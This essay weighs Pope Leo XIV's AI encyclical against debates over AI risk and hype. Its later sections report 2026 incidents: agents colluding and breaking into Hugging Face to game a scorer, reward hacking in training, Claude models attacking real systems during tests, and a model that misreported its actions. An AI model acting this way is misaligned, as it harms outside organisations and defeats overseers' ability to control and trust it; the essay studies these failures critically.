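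Good intentions are also harder to act on in AI development than in older kinds of engineering. A conscientious aircraft maker can check the parts, but developers of AI models, which Olah described as "grown", have no comparable list of parts to check. They can test how a system behaves, as the laboratory did when it read the ratings, but tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

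A defender of the critique might object that the laboratory that seemed to do everything right fell short, because the humility and prudence the critique recommends would have kept it from releasing a system it did not understand. But if paragraph 98 is correct, nobody fully understands any current AI system, so a rule against releasing systems one does not understand would block them all. Some of the critics might welcome that, but Leo does not ask for it. By Mowshowitz's account, he goes on to describe AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance. Humility then gives a laboratory a reason to ask how much ignorance is tolerable in a given use, but the laboratory still has to judge the answer for itself.

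Leo's concern with concentrated power bears on such failures, though it doesn't explain them. Aaron Fulkerson, the head of a data security company, told Field that one or two laboratories could become the "cognitive infrastructure" of every industry. He compared this with an unintended fault at the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted banks, hospitals and airlines around the world. If one benefits office uses the laboratory's system, sixty people lose their money, but if every office in the country uses it, the same mistake happens in all of them at once. Breaking up a monopoly would not have stopped the system from learning to reassure people, but it would have limited the number of people it misled.

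Officials who want people to give up may also get a system that does something else. In the table this happens to help the claimants, because paying them is the fastest way to close a case. But a system rewarded for closing cases might equally learn to delete them or to send threats, which even the officials might be ashamed of. People with bad aims usually want some particular bad thing, which somewhat limits what they order. Nothing keeps their system within that limit unless training happened to teach it to stay there.

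Replacing the officials, or changing their minds, would solve the problem quickly if the system had been obeying them. Honest officials could tell it to write clear letters, and it would probably do so. But if the system had learned to delete cases, it would go on deleting them, even under honest officials, until somebody found out and retrained it.

### Whether a machine has to understand in order to do harm

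Häggström traces Leo's silence to paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI only imitates certain functions of human intelligence. He suspects that somebody who believes this can easily come to assume that AI will never be capable enough to challenge humanity's place in the world. He points out that the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who helped popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", also deny that these systems are intelligent and dismiss existential risk.

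Leo's view of machines cannot be the whole explanation for his silence. *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 note, denied machine understanding just as firmly and still called for serious attention to the threat to humanity's survival.

There are other explanations, though none rests on much evidence. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz blames the drafters, whom he calls kindly but cloistered bureaucrats. John-Clark Levin, who has been discussing advanced AI with Vatican officials since June 2025, describes them more favourably in the ChinaTalk discussion. He found even sceptical older clerics willing to listen, and he reports that Bishop Paul Tighe, a lead author of *Antiqua et Nova*, toured the San Francisco laboratories earlier in 2026. Leo may also have avoided forecasts because he wanted a text that Catholics could cite for generations, and he writes in paragraph 98 that statements about AI quickly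 become outdated.

Whatever Leo's reasons were, "AI is not dangerous" does not follow from "AI does not understand." The benefits system misled people without knowing what a disability is, just as the billing agent rewrote its tests without knowing what a bill is. Häggström objects mainly to the premise, because he thinks machines can be intelligent. But a reader who accepts all of paragraph 99 can still reject the conclusion, so people can take the danger of misalignment seriously before philosophers and theologians agree about machine minds.

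In the ChinaTalk discussion, Levin describes a real case of the same kind. He says the algorithms that choose what people see on social media are "neutral in intent". They maximise advertising revenue, and so they show angry people more of what makes them angry. Leo condemns such systems in the encyclical without supposing that they understand anger. So he already accepts, for social media, that a machine can do harm by maximising a measure it does not understand. But a social media company can see the effect and often profits from it, so this case is much easier for the critique than that of the well-meaning laboratory.

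Severe loss of control is harder to discuss in these terms, because it seems to require more than a good score on a crude measure. A system that got around human oversight might have to predict when people would check on it and behave well until they had gone. Many people would say this takes understanding. Whether paragraph 99 rules out such a system depends on what Leo means by "understanding".

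Hwang distinguishes the ordinary sense of "understanding", in which many things can perform acts of understanding, from the Christian sense, in which only human beings understand, by definition. He recommends the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas as a guide to separating the question of who has a soul from that of what a thing can do. Levin agrees that Leo uses words such as "imitate" and "understand" almost as technical terms of theology. He worries that the average person, hearing that AI cannot understand, will infer that it cannot do dangerous things that require deep understanding in humans.

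On Hwang's reading, paragraph 99 has no bearing on risk. Leo's list of what AI lacks includes experiences, a body, joy and pain, and a moral conscience, and a system needs none of these to predict when an inspector will visit. If Leo instead meant that AI lacks understanding in the ordinary sense, he made a factual claim that researchers could test. Given paragraph 98, he can't settle that claim himself, so this reading gives him no grounds for dismissing the danger either.

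The same distinction helps with a dispute about Olah's speech. Häggström thinks Olah hinted that paragraph 99 is wrong, and Mowshowitz thinks he disagreed with it outright. But Olah claimed only that his team finds states that work like joy or fear. Leo can accept that such states exist and still deny that anybody feels them. If a state that worked like fear led a system to avoid being switched off, the people responsible for the system would have the same problem whether or not it felt afraid.

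Häggström also argues against the premise. Critics of AI often say that a model only predicts the next word, or only multiplies matrices, and so cannot be intelligent. He answers that a human brain consists only of atoms and particles bumping into one another, yet intelligence emerges from them. He concedes that a pope can escape this argument, because a pope believes that humans also have immortal souls, and he thinks Leo is mistaken but coherent. The concession is fair, but belief in the soul supports only the claim that human understanding is unique, and it implies no limit on how well a machine without a soul can plan, write software or persuade people.

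So neither paragraph 99 nor anything Leo says elsewhere commits him to the view that misaligned systems are harmless. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Carlo Martinucci, a Roman Catholic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. Martinucci thought people had expected the wrong thing from a letter on Catholic social doctrine. He also expected everyone to focus on paragraph 99, and advised people not to play down paragraph 98. His example shows that a Catholic can accept the encyclical and still take the danger as seriously as many AI researchers do.

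But not mentioning a danger can mislead people, even without denying it. If a doctor discusses a patient's sleep, diet and posture but never mentions the lump on his neck, the patient will probably assume that the lump is harmless. Häggström makes this complaint, and Martinucci's defence does not fully answer it, because most readers will not start with their own 10 per cent estimate.

The analyst at ChinaTalk defends Leo XIV's attention to present harms on different grounds. *Rerum Novarum* appeared more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began, so by comparison Leo XIV has spoken early. The analyst adds that, in Leo's view, people who neglect the problems AI causes today will be badly placed to solve tomorrow's. This second argument has some merit, since a country that has learned to inspect the letters its benefits offices send will have inspectors, and some experience, when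 more dangerous systems arrive. The comparison with 1891 is less reassuring. Leo XIII could write late because later laws on wages and working hours could still correct much of the harm the factories had done. People who had lost control of AI in the strict sense could not correct that with later laws.

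## The view that talk of AI catastrophe belongs to the problem

Some readers praised *Magnifica Humanitas* for leaving out the discussion of superintelligence that Häggström and Transformer had hoped to find. They think AI companies benefit from talk of superintelligence, even frightening talk, and that a pope who took it up would be helping them. In their view, the story of the all-powerful machine is itself a product of the technocratic paradigm, and Leo XIV was right to write about work, weapons and monopolies.

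### Leo's own grounds

In paragraph 14 Leo warns against fuelling "unfounded fears" and also objects to "naïve enthusiasms". The first phrase leaves open which fears are unfounded. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy would include the fear of it, while Häggström would call that fear one of the better founded ones. Leo has since said that fears of rogue AI are not "fake news", so paragraph 14 should not be read as a blanket dismissal.

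Leo gives a more substantial reason in paragraphs 115 to 117 and 126 to 128. He treats transhumanism and posthumanism, which *Antiqua et Nova* had already criticised, as the ideology of some centres of technological power, and in his view these ideas matter because powerful people hold them.

Getting from there to silence about superintelligence takes a further step. An engineer who hopes that machines will surpass humanity and one who fears it both see human beings as an early stage that something more capable can replace. This view also makes engineers the most important people alive. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* makes a similar point, that boosters and doomers are less different than they look because both proclaim the technology's awesome power. A pope who discussed how to survive superintelligence would already have accepted this view of human beings.

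This view fits some people in the industry, but not everyone who worries about AI catastrophe. Someone who shares Leo's view that every human being is irreplaceable has more reason to fear replacement than a transhumanist, who might welcome it. And the billing agent's altering of its tests did not depend on anyone's views about the future of humanity.

### Criti-hype

Profitable alarm is usually called "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word. As Belshaw explains in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel first used it for critical writing that feeds on hype and even adds to it. Belshaw found the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors. If a campaigner writes in horror that Meta can make people buy anything, Meta's advertisers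 will read it as a recommendation.

Other writers have since applied the word to the companies. The presenter of Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which features Vinsel, says people claim a technology could ruin us "when they're selling something". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour says that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He adds that the fantasy distracts from damage AI is already doing.

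Prospect focuses more on who counts as an expert. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others had said similar things for years, but his posts set off a political scramble. Prospect blames reporters for assuming that the people who make a technology must know best, and says the industry has been able to set the terms of debate. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains about how the news constructs expertise.

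*Deconstructing AI Hype* (Green, 2026) leaves aside whether the industry's claims are accurate and argues that hype does harm because it helps the industry concentrate power and money, spreads AI quickly through every sector and deprives the public of a say. Green therefore doubts that teaching people more about AI is the answer, and recommends undermining the legitimacy of those who hype it and building collective power. This is close to Leo's complaint about private digital power. But because Green leaves accuracy aside, his argument can't show that the warnings of catastrophe are false.

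Regulators have a more practical reason to distrust this language. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and several American authorities opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They hold that a model's outputs simply result from human processes and decisions. Leo says nearly the same in paragraph 9.

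The critics are right that a company can blame its machine to avoid responsibility. But human decisions also shaped the coin agent, and its researchers still did not know what they had taught it.

Vinsel advises critics to study technologies that are already hurting people. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology then research the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which have not harmed anyone. Leo's choice of subjects follows this advice fairly well, since people are already being hurt through jobs and weapons.

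### How two reviewers apply the charge

UnHerd reviewed the encyclical the day after it came out. The reviewer says an executive who frets that his product will cause mass unemployment and robot totalitarianism is making a "corporate humblebrag", and that the people selling AI largely defined the discussion of it until Leo. The reviewer praises Leo for denying that AI is intelligent in the human sense and for warning about monopolies, and describes him as "no doomer".

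Up to that point the review reads as an endorsement, but the reviewer then explains why the encyclical is not the first thing to recommend to somebody curious about AI. It is 40,000 words long, of which 3,500 summarise earlier encyclicals. It is too apologetic about the Church's right to speak, and it is politer about the rich than Leo XIII or Pius XI, who attacked a "despotic economic dictatorship". Its account of how human thought differs from AI is too short and vague to affect the debate about machine consciousness.

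None of these complaints is about superintelligence. If anything, the reviewer wanted Leo to distance himself further from the industry, and wished the encyclical had made Olah too embarrassed to tell the Vatican audience that models show "evidence of introspection".

The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* makes the same charge without using the word. Its columnist praises Leo for avoiding doom, utopia and talk of inevitability, and for not "wasting time on 'alignment'". The columnist's only objection is to Olah's presence at the launch. The columnist writes that Anthropic wanted to polish its image as the lesser evil, although it had recently dropped a promise to pause training if its safety work fell behind. The column reduces Olah's speech to the familiar message that the product is so dangerous and mysterious that everyone else should stand back.

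The suspicion is reasonable, but two details count against the column. Leo does discuss alignment, and his demand in paragraph 107 for open debate about it criticizes the companies more sharply than silence would have. The columnist also seems to have judged Olah's statement that engineers grow AI systems by who said it. The columnist can't "begin to get into how wrong" Olah was, but Leo says much the same in paragraph 98, where he calls AI "cultivated".

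### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest secular case for Leo's priorities in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their case does not depend on anyone's motives. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject treating it as a separate species. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They find superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

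Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how long a technology takes to change the world. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations adopt the products, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can go. A model that reads X-rays well might exist next year, but a company must still build it into something a hospital can buy, a regulator must approve it, and radiologists must learn when to distrust it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. They think more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

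"AI as Normal Technology" also warns that if governments take drastic measures because they fear an uncontrollable superintelligence, and AI turns out to be a normal technology, those measures will make things worse. The real problems would then be like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. A Catholic can use this argument to defend Leo without mentioning the soul. It is also consistent with his refusal to treat technological change as inevitable.

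But Narayanan and Kapoor have never said that the fear of AI catastrophe is a marketing trick. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they denied that "normal" means mundane or predictable. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were researching them.

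*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but says this does not imply that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically correct, and Narayanan now partly meets it by adding a condition. In a July 2026 lecture, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

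The break-ins of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to make larger concessions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a system. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

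Kapoor and Narayanan think other parts of their view have held up. The agents covered their tracks badly, and their misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm. Known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and the two expect companies to do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. In the billing example, that would favour locking the test folder over further training.

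Even so, their argument has changed since 2025, when they said that keeping control needed neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. In 2026 they say that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem", that technical and policy measures are urgently needed, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They agree with Nguyen and colleagues about liability, but add that recognising a company's responsibility does not show how to prevent the next incident. I think this is the better position, because investigators can blame OpenAI's managers and still need to know why the agents behaved as they did.

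By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were founding a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call alignment one part of a broad set of defences and say that resilience, the most neglected part, must become central. They plan to track how close AI is to improving itself, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had produced. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that technology fit them, a criticism that might apply to Leo on some subjects. A Catholic can still cite them to defend Leo's emphasis on institutions and present harms, but they no longer offer much support for ignoring misaligned agents altogether.

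### The complaint that Leo is too gloomy

The technology policy think tank ITIF objects to the encyclical from the other direction. Its *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* approves of Leo's warning against unfounded fears but says he did not heed it. ITIF says he dwells on lost jobs, social control, inequality and autonomous weapons, and gives little space to what AI can do for patients or people with little schooling. It compares this to a food policy that focuses on contamination and neglects feeding the hungry.

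The comparison has some force. Leo acknowledges that AI can "heal, connect, educate and protect", and restraining AI would not by itself give a country better clinics. ITIF's argument about moral neutrality is weaker. ITIF says that a person can use a hammer to build a home or to hurt someone, and that Leo makes AI morally suspect although technologies have no agency of their own. Leo's claim doesn't depend on technologies having agency. The video service that ranks clips by minutes watched has none, but its design still favours one value over others.

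The hammer is also a bad model for the billing agent, which learned to alter the tests it has to pass. On this point, Leo's paragraph 98 describes the technology more accurately than ITIF does.

UnHerd considers Leo's worries about monopoly and unemployment sensible, while ITIF thinks they lean towards dystopia. Each finds some of the other's fears exaggerated, so the warning against unfounded fears in paragraph 14 doesn't establish which fears are unfounded. Citing that paragraph is therefore not enough to dismiss superintelligence.

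### Warnings from people with something to sell

The critics of criti-hype are right that companies have an interest in sounding dangerous. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports scepticism about why Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who usually disagree about regulation, all began calling for a slowdown within a few weeks. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames the panic on people believing the industry's stories. He argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server, which he does not consider real hacking. But this is what alignment researchers worry about, that an agent will follow a logical path to somewhere its makers did not want it to go, so the problem remains in his less dramatic account.

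A warning can be true even when the company issuing it stands to gain. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. If she believes that companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the warnings give her no evidence either way, and her estimate stays at 10 per cent rather than falling to zero. If she thinks they are 90 per cent likely to warn when the danger is real and 60 per cent likely when it isn't, her estimate rises to about 14 per cent.

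She should lower it only if she thinks companies are more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. That is possible, because a firm with a dangerous product might prefer to keep quiet. But OpenAI has kept disclosing its agents' misbehaviour while the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general investigate the company, which is hard to explain as advertising.

Many people who warn of AI catastrophe have no product to sell. Prospect blames the industry for the panic but names several such people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, years before the current chatbots went on sale. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

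Berkeley professor Stuart Russell has asked how people can keep power over machines "far more powerful than ourselves", according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article also reports that a UN scientific panel on AI treats loss of control as a practical threshold rather than science fiction.

Some people outside the companies surely do repeat the companies' story, as a defender of the charge could say. But the dates of Bostrom's writings suggest that the influence also ran the other way, and that the industry took over a worry philosophers already had. The defender could add that authors and professors gain attention from alarming claims, but people who deny the danger gain attention too.

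None of this requires a pope to adopt the companies' language. Leo could have left Olah off the programme, ignored every executive's forecast, and still asked Russell's question about power. That question is close to what Leo means by preventing technology "from dominating humanity".

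## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about makers' intentions

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers, and in September OpenAI gave up a planned release because of how the model behaved in tests. These cases raise the same questions as the billing agent, but about real systems: what the makers wanted, what the system did, what people got wrong, and how much of the system's behaviour their mistakes explain.

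Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. A company may blame its model to protect its managers, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, or blame a badly configured test to make the model look fit to sell. Outside investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, also reported on the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

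OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. Companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that they would not hide what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

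METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained high-level access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

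METR concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60 per cent were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records. These interests overlapped, since 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions. Fortune (2026) had given an earlier explanation in July, that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass, and OpenAI's August report still says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

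METR's explanation makes sense of the agents' puzzling choice of target. Many of them had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so there was no honest solution to steal. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the data that counted as proof of success. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the proof. As METR understands it, OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

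The billing agent exploited a measure that its engineers actually used. At OpenAI, by contrast, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to find clues about how to deceive an examiner who did not exist. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they did not need to do it to get a good score.

OpenAI's staff contributed a good deal to the outcome. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that impossible work drove them to look for ways around it. OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over a shared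 internal service, and it shut that service down. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", and says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

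This fits the papal critique. OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility", and Leo XIV would ask who did the balancing and what they stood to gain. Whether rivals or deadlines influenced the decision to resume the tests can only be inferred. The racing argument is plausible background to this incident, but the investigation does not confirm it, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its response.

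Better security would have kept the agents in, but it would not explain why agents that recognised a limit went past it. METR read the models' written reasoning and found that they often described the attack as outside their task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. One refused on the ground that the activity was malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

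OpenAI had also meant to keep these agents isolated from each other, but some deliberately ended their runs, or risked ruining their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective," while weighing such a sacrifice.

METR's figures on motive are rough. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to classify them and did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the participants. METR caught several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

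### What training had rewarded

METR's remit also did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI studied that question by searching the records of millions of past runs, and its findings closely resemble the billing example.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. The copy matched, so the agent received its reward, and training made such behaviour more likely. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and altered the record, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack. In one of these runs, the agent also tried more often to probe parts of the computer system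 that it should not have accessed.

The message board seems to have a different origin. OpenAI trains its agents to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that some of them generalised from this and began leaving notes for one another elsewhere, even when the tool was switched off. The overall rate of such contacts stayed about the same during the run that OpenAI examined, but more serious ones, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common. The coin agent is the closer comparison, because people taught the agents a habit that was useful in one setting and the agents carried it into another where nobody wanted it.

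Human decisions lie behind both findings. OpenAI admits it cannot ensure that every problem in such large training runs is solvable in the intended way, and it chose to train on that scale. A follower of Leo could reasonably say that OpenAI put speed ahead of inspection. OpenAI also says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, and that a clever shortcut is sometimes what its engineers want. A person grading one run can usually tell ingenuity from cheating, but training applies a reward automatically to millions of runs, so engineers have to define the difference in advance.

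OpenAI's analysis is retrospective, not a controlled experiment. To show that faulty tasks caused the bad conduct, researchers would have to train two copies of a model identically, except for repairing the tasks given to one, and compare them. The graphs show bad conduct increasing during training, but not how much it would have increased with repaired tasks. The coin experiment was better controlled, but it used a far simpler agent.

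After the attack, OpenAI made one direct comparison by giving models the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software that come with its products. Their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold, which indicates that the setting has a large effect. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. It also does not show where the tendency came from.

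### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

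In these tests, Anthropic intended each model to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into an imaginary company's computers. It told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, the models did have internet access. When the models came across real computers, they assumed these were part of the exercise.

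Three models were involved, and they behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, broke into a company that happened to share its name with the imaginary one, and obtained several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay", but it persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
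- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It then worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This explanation is persuasive for most of what happened. Someone who follows a false map onto a neighbour's land has made an honest mistake, and the person who drew the map should be held responsible.

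Anthropic says that where a model recognised a real system and carried on, it assumed that the system was part of the challenge. This explanation is weaker for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs and gives no reason for the other two. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed, and that it will do more training in this area. The company therefore treats at least some of the conduct as a fault in the model.

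The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why one of them stopped, because it applied to all three. The newest model behaved best, which may mean that training had improved. Anthropic warns against relying on this pattern, because the models faced different scenarios that nobody had designed as a comparison.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but did not release it. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company said on 28 September that the model had not met its standards. In internal tests, it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them.

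OpenAI wanted a persistent model and had a commercial reason to train for one, because customers complain about an assistant that gives up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", the company's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

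The company also wanted a model that stayed in bounds and reported honestly, and it cancelled a launch when it did not get one. The model's conduct worked against its makers even if, as a sceptic could argue, OpenAI was under investigation and caution served its interests. OpenAI does not yet know why the model got worse. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will look for the root cause and use the same underlying model for later versions.

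The evidence for this case is thin. All three articles rely on an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*, and none gives a figure for how often the model misreported its work or how much worse it was than the previous model.

| Case | What the makers wanted | What the system did | What people contributed | What that leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | A measurement of each agent's skill, with the agents working alone | About 1,200 agents made contact and about 700 attacked an outside company, mostly for clues about the scorer | Impossible tasks, weak isolation, alarms that staff did not follow up | Why agents that knew the limit ignored it, and why some gave up their own tasks to help others |
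| OpenAI's earlier training runs | Agents that solve tasks and cooperate through an official tool | Cheating became more common and unauthorised contacts more serious | Faulty tasks, rewards for results that agents had obtained by cheating, training on a scale that defeats inspection | How much of this would have appeared with sound tasks |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July 2026 | Practice attacks on imaginary companies | Models broke into three real organisations | An open internet connection, a false statement in the instructions, too little monitoring | Why one model carried on after recognising a real target and another stopped |
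| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A persistent assistant that stays within its limits | It exceeded its authority and misreported its actions in tests | Training that favoured finishing the task | Why honesty declined, which OpenAI is still investigating |

### How much the makers' intentions explain

Every row of the table contains a human failing, and better work by people would have prevented the harm in the two break-ins. Guardini's gap between power and responsibility describes the Anthropic case better than Leo's definition of the technocratic paradigm does. Two firms connected a system capable of real attacks to a network, and neither checked where the network led. They could have been this careless with power without caring only about profit.

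The agents' persistence is the best evidence for the critique. OpenAI wants models that keep going because long tasks are likely to make the most money. Its agents kept going past every barrier, and GPT-6.1 Astra carried on when it should have asked. If technology takes on the character of its makers, as Leo claims, then the agents' failure to stop reflects an industry that dislikes being told to wait.

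Yet the same makers wanted their systems to respect limits. They wrote the limits into the instructions, and OpenAI cancelled a product over them. Training instilled the drive to finish tasks more strongly than respect for limits. A defender of the critique can say that OpenAI really wanted finished tasks more, since it rewarded them. That argument has some merit, but OpenAI says it discovered many of these rewards for trespassing only when it searched its records after the attack. Ambition led it to train at a speed and scale at which it could miss these rewards, but it did not intend them.

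Some of the conduct is hard to trace to any human ambition, even an unacknowledged one. A company that wants to win has no use for agents that spoil their own tasks for the sake of other agents, or that spend days trying to fool a check nobody is running. Human decisions caused this conduct, as Nguyen and colleagues insist, but that does not mean anyone wanted anything like it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That description is convenient for OpenAI, but here it is also accurate.

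The Anthropic incidents are closer to the border between the two sides of the earlier table about the benefits office. Most of what Claude did belongs on the side where the system does what its makers intend, though Claude did it in the wrong place. The runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a company was real belong on the side where the system does not.

The critique would explain far more of the Hugging Face attack if internal messages showed that managers knew training was rewarding break-ins and tolerated it because test scores were rising.

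### Why a few incidents do not settle the odds

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last. OpenAI describes it as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". They disagree about what the attack implies for the future, and the known facts do not show who is right.

Counting the agents makes the evidence look larger than it is. Nearly all of the 700 were copies of one model, they faced the same test, and they urged each other on. The attack is good evidence of what went wrong in this case, but for estimating how often such things happen, it is closer to one event than to 700.

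The Anthropic figures are also hard to use because they do not show how many models had a chance to misbehave. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic does not say how many of the other runs encountered a real system. The rate of bad conduct among models that did could be much higher. Anthropic's review also counted only cases that ended in a break-in, so it left out any model that reached the internet, understood where it was and stopped.

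Tests with the safeguards switched off also don't show directly what happens in ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 1,000 oversteps its limits in such a test, and that normal safeguards make this a hundred times rarer, or one in 100,000. A company whose customers start ten million sessions would still see about 100 cases. A reader could honestly describe this result as a great improvement or as a hundred incidents.

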